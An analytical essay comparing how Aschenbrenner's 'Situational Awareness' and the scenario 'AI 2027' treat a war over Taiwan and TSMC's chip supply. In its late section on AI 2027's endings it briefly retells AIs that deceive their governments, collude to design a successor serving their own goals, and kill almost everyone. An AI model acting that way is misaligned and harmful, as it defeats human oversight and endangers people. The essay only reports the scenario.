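# How AI-risk scenarios treat a conflict over Taiwan: "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

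## Why forecasts of advanced AI have to reckon with Taiwan

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips, and one firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of them. Most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and has refused to rule out taking by force. Any forecast of AI over the next few years therefore assumes, even if only implicitly, that those factories will or won't keep running. Two widely read forecasts, "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027", mention the danger but discuss it only briefly.

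"Situational Awareness", a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, could plausibly arrive by 2027. Such systems would then do the research that improves AI, setting off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability that would lead to superintelligence before the decade is out. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Aschenbrenner expects the United States government to take charge along the way, in an effort the essays call The Project. Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, now runs an AI investment fund built on the same thesis, according to Goldman's (2025) profile in *Fortune*. In November 2026 he told the fund's investors to expect superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026),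 in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story that gives dates for its events. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding early in 2027, uses the resulting systems in its own research and has superintelligence by the end of the year, with China and its leading company, DeepCent, only months behind. The story then has two endings. If OpenBrain keeps racing, its AI deceives the government and kills everyone. If it slows down, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and ends up with a superintelligence controlled by a small committee.

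The two texts differ in form, so their passages on Taiwan should be read differently. Aschenbrenner makes his claims directly. *AI 2027* describes one imagined future, and an official raising an invasion in that future does not mean its five authors think an invasion is likely. In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his coauthors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that they thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when a particular one is improbable. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with their median estimates somewhat later.

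### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A fabrication plant, or fab, uses lithography machines to print circuits onto the wafer in extremely clean rooms, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. A logic die is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough, so each AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the logic dies and the memory stacks on a single base.

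Taiwan's role in producing AI chips varies by step. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent. TSMC also owns Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), the packaging method that nearly every major AI chip uses. Memory is the exception, because almost all of it is made by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and the American company Micron. Even memory is not entirely separate, though, since parts of the memory chips come from logic wafers.

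The 90 percent figure is for TSMC as a whole, which no longer makes all its advanced chips in Taiwan. CNAS takes the figure from an October 2024 magazine article, so it is a poor guide to how much work has since moved to the United States.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is producing chips on its 4-nanometer process, and the company plans five more fabs there as part of a $165 billion investment. (Smaller nanometer numbers refer to newer generations of the technology.) But the newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, need the 3-nanometer process. Arizona's second fab should begin 3-nanometer production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than TSMC had planned. The building is finished and TSMC is now installing the machines, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

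On the same call, TSMC made clear that its manufacturing will stay centered in Taiwan. Over the next few years it intends to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging there and five or six abroad. Roughly seven in ten of the new plants would be in Taiwan, though the number of plants is only a rough measure of output. The company is adding another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for 2028 and is looking at sites in Texas.

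Packaging further weakens the Arizona hedge. As of January 2026, chips made in Arizona still had to return to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to *TSMC Risk*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. A fab outside the war zone helps little if its chips have to enter the war zone to be finished. Servers depend on Taiwan too. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counted 150 Taiwanese supply partners behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone. President Trump has predicted that the United States will have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. According to the Council's article, shortages of labor and water make it doubtful that American fabs will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches its decisive stage. The dates in *AI 2027* support that doubt, because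 superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, before plants due in 2028 or 2029 could open. Aschenbrenner's looser dates, with AGI around 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, leave such plants a little time to matter.

### The shortage of 2026

CNAS finds that chips overtook electric power as the main constraint on AI in 2026. Power for data centers had been the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, ranked it above chips. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run near or above 100 percent, partly because the company has put off maintenance. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for advanced capacity was about three times what TSMC could make. Customers have booked the 2-nanometer lines through 2028, as well as all the capacity of a fourth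 Arizona fab on which construction had not begun. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

Much of this evidence comes from executives, who have reasons to exaggerate demand for their own products, but chip rental prices are harder to distort. The Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023, should have become cheaper to rent as better ones arrived, yet CNAS reports that it cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. AI companies have also turned away business. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours in March 2026. It had added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February alone, and Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) judge in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that it would have added more with more computing power.

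TSMC spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as ChatGPT's success was leading its customers to spend more. A fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so this caution led to the shortage of 2026. TSMC then spent $41 billion in 2025 and began 2026 planning to spend $52–56 billion, a forecast it had raised to $60–64 billion by October. Wei has warned that the 2026 spending will add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. In April, Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027, but SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, expects capacity to fall short for at least two more years, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

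Memory supply is about as tight. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. The packaging shortage, the worst bottleneck in 2023, has eased, but it still appears to have led analysts to cut their forecasts of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million.

The shortage would make it harder for AI companies to cope with losing chips from Taiwan. Companies that install every chip as soon as they get it have no large reserve to use if deliveries stop. AI firms also used to get more chips by outbidding smartphone makers for the same production lines, but SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027. If a war left only the fabs outside Taiwan, there would be little phone production left to convert.

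### Chips already running and chips not yet made

A war in Taiwan would stop the supply of new computing power for AI, but data centers in places like Virginia and Texas would keep training and running AI systems on the hardware they already have. The effect of losing that supply would depend on how fast the total stock of computing power was growing. CNAS reports that production of AI computing power has been rising by more than three times a year.

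As a rough calculation, which is not CNAS's, suppose chip production triples every year and then stops completely. The last year's chips would make up two thirds of the installed stock, since all earlier years together produced half as many. If production had continued, the stock would have tripled in each of the next two years. The world would therefore have a third of the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, and a ninth after two. Both fractions overstate the loss, because fabs outside Taiwan would keep producing some chips and the shortage may already be holding growth below a tripling. Even so, the loss would be very small in the first weeks and very large by the second or third year.

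Compute is also only one driver of AI progress. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. Researchers could continue that work on chips already installed, although their experiments also require compute. A forecaster can treat the loss of new supply as minor if they expect the intelligence explosion within months of a war, but not if they expect it five years later.

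The kind of war matters as well. "Chip disruption" can mean any of several events that differ mainly in how long the loss lasts.

In a blockade, China would stop ships and aircraft from reaching the island. The fabs would survive, but they could not ship their chips and would soon run short of imported fuel and materials. If the blockade ended after two months, production could largely recover. An invasion would endanger workers and equipment, and its effect on the chip supply is the hardest to predict. Even if Chinese forces captured a fab intact, it would need foreign machines, spare parts and materials that the United States and its allies would presumably withhold. Destroying the fabs would disrupt the supply longest, because replacing them would take years of construction. Stratechery stresses that Chinese missiles could destroy them without an invasion.

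### Slower AI, or a harder race

Chip disruption could push AI development in two directions, and the more obvious is a slowdown. According to CNAS, companies that run short of compute already ration customers, raise prices, cut research and train smaller models. A cutoff would force them to do all of these at once and for longer. On this view, a war over Taiwan would give the world more time before superintelligence.

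The opposite view is that a crisis over chips would draw governments into AI development. A state that could no longer buy more compute would have strong reason to take control of what it has, merge its companies' efforts and push the combined project as fast as possible, with less patience for safety work. CNAS already makes a milder version of this argument. It calls chips a strategic resource and argues that the shortage alone, without a war, gives Washington more reason to ensure that every chip goes to its highest-value use.

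A war over Taiwan can slow AI as a whole and still speed up the race among the leading projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country expects to have 100 units of compute, of which its leading AI project would get 20. War cuts the total to 50, and the government responds by giving the project half. The project now has 25 units instead of 20, even though the country has half the compute it expected. This gain is limited, because the government can hand over the remaining chips only once, while the shortfall in new supply grows every year.

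Two claims about cause are also easy to confuse. The first is that the AI race causes the conflict. Stratechery argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would change to eliminating TSMC. The second is that a conflict, whatever its cause, intensifies the race once it is under way. China might act against Taiwan over sovereignty, without considering AI at all, and the fight over the remaining chips would still follow.

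The Council on Foreign Relations article casts doubt on the first claim. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop domestic firms from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC. A government that planned to seize the fabs for their output probably wouldn't be preparing to do without them. This is a good argument against expecting a war of seizure. It is much weaker against a war of denial, in which China destroys the fabs so that nobody has them, and may even support the opposite conclusion, since a China that no longer relies on TSMC loses less if TSMC is destroyed. Stratechery concludes that Chinese companies should be able to buy from TSMC, so that Beijing too has something to lose.

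## What "Situational Awareness" says about Taiwan

Aschenbrenner's main remarks on Taiwan fill a single paragraph near the end of the essay on competition with China in "Situational Awareness". After mentioning the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and the Chinese Communist Party's belief that taking Taiwan is its destiny, he points to an "eerie convergence": he thought AGI might arrive around 2027, and people who follow Taiwan were saying that China would be ready to invade by 2027. He puts a question mark after both dates. He expects the convergence to grow as the world wakes up to AGI, and asks the reader to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. He concludes that there is a "real chance" that the last stage of the AGI race takes place "with the backdrop of world war", in which case "all bets are off".

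The paragraph implies in passing that AI is making a war more likely, because the convergence would grow as governments notice AGI, and that the chips would be part of what the two sides are fighting over. It gives no probability for an invasion and does not describe what would happen to the fabs.

A footnote to the same passage deals with attacks on data centers. Aschenbrenner imagines several countries racing toward superintelligence. Before the leader's advantage becomes permanent, there is a short period when it has the AI but hasn't yet built the missile defenses or drone swarms that the AI could design. A rival then has a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters. Aschenbrenner does not extend this argument to TSMC's fabs, and it would apply to them only in part. Destroying them would not affect a cluster already running, so a rival would have to act earlier, while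 the leader still needed more chips.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a podcast interview from the day the essays came out, Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner why China wouldn't simply invade Taiwan. Aschenbrenner said that Taiwan watchers talk about the "terrible twenties" because, after years of tight budgets, American naval capacity will reach a low point in the late 2020s, just when China says it wants to be ready. He thought an invasion would look appealing then, though perhaps not for the sake of the fabs, since a remote shutoff could disable their machines. He also repeated the uranium comparison, adding that Berlin nearly caused a nuclear war several times even without the uranium. Budgets and shipbuilding schedules have nothing to do with AI, so this answer makes the two dates look more like a coincidence than the essay does.

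### Why he puts data centers ahead of fabs

Despite the Berlin comparison, Aschenbrenner does not want chip production moved to the United States as fast as possible. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the essay on data centers and power, he calls American fabs nice to have, as insurance against trouble over Taiwan, but less critical than American data centers. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the AGI data center abroad to building and storing the finished bombs there.

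The argument is that a government with physical access to a data center could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. It could also seize the machines and run AGI itself, or get its way merely by threatening to do these things. Hosting a fab gives a government none of these powers over a finished model. Aschenbrenner was thinking mainly of the Middle East, where some companies were planning large clusters. He told Patel that losing even a quarter of the world's compute to such states would leave an uncomfortably thin advantage of three to one.

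Aschenbrenner's two uranium comparisons are in tension, though both can be true. In the first, which is about war, having the raw material in a contested place could bring on a world war. In the second, which is about theft, having it abroad is tolerable. The second understates how hard fabs are to replace. Patel mentioned in the interview that Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had hoped to buy every uranium deposit on Earth, without realizing how many there were. A country that lost access to one deposit could therefore look for another, whereas one that lost access to TSMC's fabs would have to spend years building new ones.

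Aschenbrenner favors Japan and South Korea for new fabs because factory projects there seemed to go better than the slow and costly American ones. TSMC has since moved up the schedule for its second Arizona fab, which weakens that judgment a little. He does not consider that both countries are close to Taiwan and host American bases, so a war that drew in the United States might reach their fabs or the shipping lanes that serve them.

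Washington has not followed his advice on data centers either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that scores his forecasts up to May 2026, describes a campus under construction in the United Arab Emirates that is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorized 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for companies there and in Saudi Arabia.

### Power, chips and TSMC's wafers

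Aschenbrenner worried less about fabs partly because he thought electricity would run short first. He explained this with rough global estimates that count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100.

| Year | AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power, as a share of US electricity | Wafers, as a share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
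| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | about 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | about 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | about 400% |

The last column compares each year's AI demand with TSMC's capacity at the time of writing, which Aschenbrenner put at 400,000 wafers a month across the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes. The figure for 2028 therefore means that AI alone would need about as many wafers as all those lines made in 2024. TSMC could meet that demand and still supply phone makers if it grew fast enough. It had roughly doubled in five years, and he thought it would have to expand at least twice as fast.

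"Situational Awareness" presents electricity as harder to secure than chips. American generation had grown barely 5 percent in a decade, utilities had committed their spare capacity to long contracts, and a large nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. Buyers might wait a year for chips, but AI companies could get more of them by taking over production for smartphones, which then made up close to half of demand for leading-edge chips. "Situational Awareness" predicts that in the near term, packaging and high-bandwidth memory will limit chip production more than the fabs will.

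Aschenbrenner was right for about two years that power would be the main constraint. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this forecast as a success, citing waits of up to six years for large gas turbines. But CNAS found that chips overtook power as the main constraint in 2026. One reason the change came earlier than his table implies is that he pooled three generations of wafers, while the newest AI chips need 3-nanometer ones. AI can therefore use most of the 3-nanometer supply while taking a modest share of all advanced wafers. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers by 2027. If TSMC makes 100,000 of these a month, the level it was building toward in 2024, AI would take 86,000, or about a fifth of Aschenbrenner's pool. This calculation is not his, and it leaves out AI chips made on older processes.

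Aschenbrenner saw the risk that TSMC would expand too slowly. He wrote that the biggest obstacle might be that the company was "not even trying", because it expected AI demand to grow by only 50 percent a year. TSMC's caution in 2023 and 2024 helped produce the shortage of 2026.

A war over Taiwan would do less damage to AI companies if power is a tighter limit than chips, because some of the chips they lost would have sat waiting for electricity anyway. If chips are the tighter limit, each lost shipment reduces the companies' computing. The United States is therefore more exposed to such a war than Aschenbrenner's ranking implied. Even on his figures, the exposure grows quickly, since AI's need for wafers quadruples between 2026 and 2028.

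### China's 7-nanometer chips

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner argues that American export controls had not put China out of the AI race, as many people in 2024 thought they had. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had shown that it could make 7-nanometer chips, which he argues is enough. Nvidia's A100, the chip behind GPT-4, used a process of that generation. Most later gains in AI chips came from better designs, which he believed China was probably stealing from the Taiwanese supply chain.

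He then calculates that China was paying two to three times as much as H100 buyers for the same computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC makes, sold for about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. An H100 performed roughly three times as well and sold for $20,000–25,000.

That penalty is proportionally smaller for a whole data center. By his estimate, making the logic die accounts for less than 5 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and memory and packaging bring the total to less than 20 percent. Most of the rest is Nvidia's profit. AI chips make up 50–60 percent of the cost of a data center. His figures imply, though he doesn't do the calculation, that tripling the cost of everything that goes into the chip would add at most about a quarter to the cost of the data center. Older chips also use more power, but China had built about as much generating capacity in ten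 years as the entire United States has. The remaining American advantage is in algorithms, which he thought might be worth as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He expected China to steal them unless the AI companies tightened their security.

Aschenbrenner calls the number of 7-nanometer chips SMIC could produce a critical open question, and he notes that people dispute how many of its chips are usable. Chinese AI chips also still used Western memory. He saw "a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years, but did not predict it.

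Aschenbrenner never connects this argument with Taiwan, so the following is an inference. If China makes its AI chips at home and the United States gets most of its own from Taiwan, losing Taiwan could hurt the United States more. American companies would have only the chips that fabs elsewhere could supply, while SMIC could in principle keep producing. China would gain relative to the United States even if it gained nothing outright. This inference depends on the unsettled question of how many chips China can make, and it leaves out damage to China itself. SMIC needs foreign equipment and materials, and a war would probably cut them off. The United States would also keep its larger stock of installed chips.

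He also gives no estimate of how long a cutoff would delay AI, either in the essays on compute, China and The Project or in his answer when Patel asked him about an invasion. His numbers suggest that a war in 2027 would leave enough chips for AGI but take away most of those meant for superintelligence. He thought a cluster costing around $100 billion would probably be enough for AGI, and told Patel that his best guess was one drawing 10 gigawatts, or about 10 million H100-equivalents. By his shipment figures, the world would have made more than that by 2026. The trillion-dollar cluster he associated with superintelligence would need 100 million, as many as he expected the whole industry to ship in 2028. But the existing chips would be scattered among competing companies, and somebody would have to bring them together.

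### What sets off The Project

That is one of the jobs he gives to The Project, which he expects to be under way by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project* he writes that Washington will want to use every AI chip it can find. The leading AI companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He pictures the government working with the AI companies somewhat as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. Allies would join too, and for the chip supply chain he gives Japan and South Korea as examples, but not Taiwan.

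The most important factor pushing the government into this is the growth of AI ability. Aschenbrenner expected systems that could beat people with doctorates at solving problems by 2025 or 2026, and agents that automate much of software engineering by 2027 or 2028. As the evidence builds up, scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. They agree sooner because of frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems on its own. He also thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies would be a major factor in the final decision.

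A war over Taiwan is not among these causes. He writes that China will probably have begun a formidable AGI effort "even if we're lucky enough to not be in a major war", and in his scenario the government steps in whether or not there is a war. The Project may take place during a war, and its leader may have to fend one off.

One of his precedents fits poorly with this. The American government formed a committee on uranium in 1939, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 and then did little until it launched a full-scale effort in December 1941. Aschenbrenner uses the story to show how slowly officials accept what scientists already know. He does not mention that the United States also entered the Second World War in December 1941. The Manhattan Project may therefore show that governments need a war as well as a scientific consensus to launch such an effort.

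Peacetime events have not yet led to The Project. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. In November 2025 President Trump issued an order that invoked the Manhattan Project and mobilized national laboratories for AI-assisted science, but it left the companies independent. The administration also loosened export controls on chips. Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so he could still be right. A crisis over Taiwan might lead to The Project, though he did not make that claim himself.

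### A deadline for readiness

The second date in the "eerie convergence" comes from the Chinese military's modernization schedule. The People's Liberation Army turns 100 on August 1, 2027, and in 2020 the Communist Party made 2027 the deadline for a "centenary goal" of modernization. Saxena (2026), in *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question*, traces how this deadline became an invasion date in American debate. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the region, told senators while seeking a larger budget that the threat to Taiwan could materialize within six years. General Mark Milley later told Congress that Davidson had apparently relied on a speech in which President Xi Jinping moved the target for being able to seize Taiwan from 2035 to 2027. Nobody has released the text of that speech. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi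 had ordered the army to be ready by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other.

Aschenbrenner's wording, "ready to invade Taiwan by 2027", accurately reflects what Burns said. But he calls it an invasion timeline and sets it beside a forecast of when AGI will arrive, even though the 2027 date is a deadline for being able to invade rather than a prediction of when an invasion will happen.

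In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that Beijing had no current plan to invade in 2027 and had set no date for unification (Taipei Times, 2026). According to the assessment, Chinese officials know that a landing would be extremely difficult and could well fail (quoted in Liang, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). China is still building the ability to take the island. The director of national intelligence told senators that Beijing will probably seek the conditions for an eventual peaceful takeover (testimony published in ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). Some China specialists think the agencies are wrong (The Washington Times, 2026).

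By the autumn, American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to four people familiar with US thinking who spoke to Reuters (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Xi has not withdrawn the 2027 goal, but his anti-corruption purges have set the military back and left only two active members, including Xi, on a commission that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election.

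*Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that General Ronald Clark, who leads the US Army in the Pacific, still treats 2027 as the deadline for his own forces to be ready. In December 2026, Admiral Sam Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, rejected 2027 as a "go by date" but warned that China's confidence was rising (Howard Altman, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, 2026).

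Nearly all of these judgments concern an invasion, but China could interrupt the chip supply without one, so a low chance of invasion in 2027 is only partly reassuring. Saxena describes Chinese plans to win without a landing by gradually increasing pressure. China could begin with coast guard "customs inspections" of ships bound for Taiwan's ports and escalate to a blockade. Taiwan imports at least 95 percent of its energy, so even a partial blockade would endanger the fabs.

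The 2026 reporting gives little support to Aschenbrenner's idea that awareness of AGI would draw the two dates closer together. The officials told Reuters that China was cautious because of purges, unfinished preparations and an election. None mentioned AI, though four anonymous sources are weak evidence of what Xi is considering. The dates may still coincide, a year later than Aschenbrenner wrote. In a November 2026 letter to investors, he said he expected superintelligence in 2028, and the officials see the danger of war rising from 2028 if Taiwan's governing party, which Beijing regards as separatist, wins again in an election that would take place regardless of AGI development.

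## What "AI 2027" says about Taiwan

Before *AI 2027* splits into its two endings, its characters discuss or prepare for a conflict over Taiwan three times, in mid-2026, February 2027 and August 2027. Each passage is only a sentence or two long, and no fighting follows.

In "AI 2027", China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, or 3 million H100-equivalents. It has smuggled in Taiwanese chips, bought older ones and made its own, which are about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary responds by nationalizing AI research. He begins to merge the best researchers into a group led by DeepCent and builds it a huge data center, the Centralized Development Zone, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The site has enough electricity for the largest single cluster in the world, but China is at least a year away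 from having the chips to fill it. Other Party members discuss "extreme measures" against the West's chip advantage. "AI 2027" raises two possibilities, a blockade of Taiwan and a full invasion, but only as questions.

The discussion of Taiwan ends there. In the next paragraph, China is also falling behind on algorithms and plans to steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. China's leaders mainly debate when to steal them, because they may get only one chance.

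China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because by then 40 percent of China's compute is inside the Zone and cut off from outside networks. Both governments move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. The dispute is over the stolen model and does not directly involve chip supply. In a footnote to the same month, "AI 2027" suggests that an arms buildup around Taiwan might be the White House's top priority at the time, but only as one example, along with a new war in the Middle East and political upheaval at home.

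By August 2027, AI systems have made research on algorithms 25 times faster at OpenBrain and 10 times faster at DeepCent, which is two months behind. Washington has tightened its export controls on chips and caught China's last spy at OpenBrain, so China must now train its own models. Doves in Beijing suggest trying harder to steal OpenBrain's model weights, perhaps by getting people inside a data center. Hawks urge action against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. "AI 2027" doesn't specify what action the hawks want or who wins the argument. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

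### Why China would want to cut the supply

In August 2027 China has 10 percent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 percent and all American companies together have 70 percent. *AI 2027* attributes DeepCent's slower progress mainly to China's shortage of compute. China can't buy the best chips and can't yet make them, so it can narrow the gap only by stealing American models or reducing the number of chips that American companies receive.

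Cutting the supply would help China only if the United States lost a larger share of its compute. If both lost the same share, OpenBrain would still have twice as much as DeepCent. The story's figures suggest that China would lose a good deal too. In the year to mid-2026, China adds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents: 800,000 from Huawei's chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports, such as Nvidia's weaker models for the Chinese market. Nearly half of China's new compute therefore comes from chips of the kind TSMC makes for Nvidia.

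In *AI 2027*, the White House tightens export controls in August 2027 to protect its lead, and Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan the same month. The tighter controls leave China with fewer Taiwanese chips to lose in a conflict. Stratechery warned about this danger, but the characters never discuss it.

The hawks' proposal is also limited because a blockade or an invasion would leave every chip in American data centers running, and American companies together have seven times as much compute as China. China has already devoted almost all of its compute to DeepCent, while American compute is still divided among competitors. "AI 2027" calls this concentration China's only advantage. China might therefore catch up with OpenBrain by cutting off new chips, but it would stay far behind the United States as a whole, and Washington could respond by combining its companies' existing compute.

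### American plans to protect the lead

In August 2027, the White House draws up a plan in case America's lead comes under threat. It would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. "AI 2027" warns in a footnote that the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, but says the government might win them over by bringing them into the project.

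In the slowdown ending, the president carries out a version of this plan in November 2027, for reasons unrelated to Taiwan. OpenBrain has just replaced its most capable model with a safer and weaker one, and DeepCent is catching up. The government effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their chief executives accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and much of their staff join the combined project. OpenBrain ends up with 50 percent of the world's compute, not the full American share of 70 percent, because the other 20 percent is scattered among small clusters, needed for critical applications or too hard to secure.

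As a last resort, the White House also asks the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centers. By August 2027 Tianwan holds about 60 percent of China's compute, or 5 million H100-equivalents, so a successful attack on that one site could destroy more than half of the country's total. The Chinese hawks have no equally quick option, because action against Taiwan would cut off only future chips and OpenBrain's data centers are spread across the United States. In *AI 2027* the leading country plans the strike, unlike in Aschenbrenner's footnote about first strikes, where a trailing country attacks the leader's clusters.

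None of the plans described in August deals with losing TSMC. To build goodwill in case of a geopolitical conflict, the White House gives its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) useful information and limited access to its AI. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which matter far more to the chip supply, are not members.

### War, a deal or effective surrender

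Neither ending of "AI 2027" depends on a war over Taiwan, and the race ending doesn't mention the island. In that ending, with DeepCent three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027, the General Secretary offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the AI itself may be dangerous. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president that there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

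In 2028 each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm themselves with drones, missiles and interceptors. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a single successor, which the old AIs design together. It is supposed to serve both nations, but the two AIs have made a compromise that serves their own goals instead. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

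According to AI 2027's *Summary*, the slowdown ending also leads to a deal. China's AI is also misaligned in this ending, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended. It is weaker than the American AI and has less compute, so the United States can offer it resources in distant space in return for its cooperation.

The summary claims more generally, outside the story, that the race to superintelligence "will end in war, a deal, or effective surrender". The leading country would by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage. Other countries would press for an agreement to prevent this and, if they couldn't get one, might go to war rather than give in. This reasoning would apply to China if it were behind in the race, even if Taiwan made no chips, though Taiwan gives China an obvious place to act.

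The claim fits the two endings, but it makes the events of November 2027 harder to explain. China has asked for a deal and the United States has refused. By the reasoning in "AI 2027", China should now be choosing between war and surrender. It does not clearly do either, and the story next turns to American politics.

*AI 2027* doesn't directly explain why the hawks fail to get their way over Taiwan. It says the later arms race ends without a war because the AIs, which by then have great influence over both governments, don't want to have to fight each other. That can't explain China's restraint in 2027, when humans still make the decisions in Beijing. The closest it comes to an explanation is a passage set in October 2027, which is about American choices and doesn't mention Taiwan. OpenBrain's less worried researchers and executives argue against slowing down because the United States would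 lose its lead unless it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem "extreme and unlikely".

The way *AI 2027* was written partly explains why it has no war over Taiwan. The scenario follows one path out of many, and the team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Its introduction compares forecasting superhuman AI in 2027 to forecasting a third world war in the same year, but describes the attempt as worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. The team also explored many other branches while writing, and later replied to another writer's scenario in which China does invade. The absence of a war is therefore weak evidence that the team considered one very unlikely.

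### A compute forecast without a war

"AI 2027" takes its compute figures from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a separate forecast by one of its authors. *Compute Forecast* estimates that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. It expects chip efficiency to improve by a factor of 1.35 each year and chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65, which together multiply the world's stock by about 2.25 a year. The stock grows slightly faster in 2027, by a factor of 2.5, partly because AI companies begin using their own specialized chips.

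Dean never mentions Taiwan or a war. The forecast examines the supply chain closely, but for ordinary bottlenecks, and identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits on production through 2027. Dean uses the expansion plans of TSMC, which has about 90 percent of its market, to help predict everyone else's. Dean calls this part of the forecast "uncertain but informed", and the uncertainty concerns things like how many usable chips a more difficult packaging method will yield. A blockade would cause a different kind of error, since it could remove most of the new supply at once.

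That would matter because, in Dean's forecast, the world makes 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, which is three fifths of the compute available at the end of the year.

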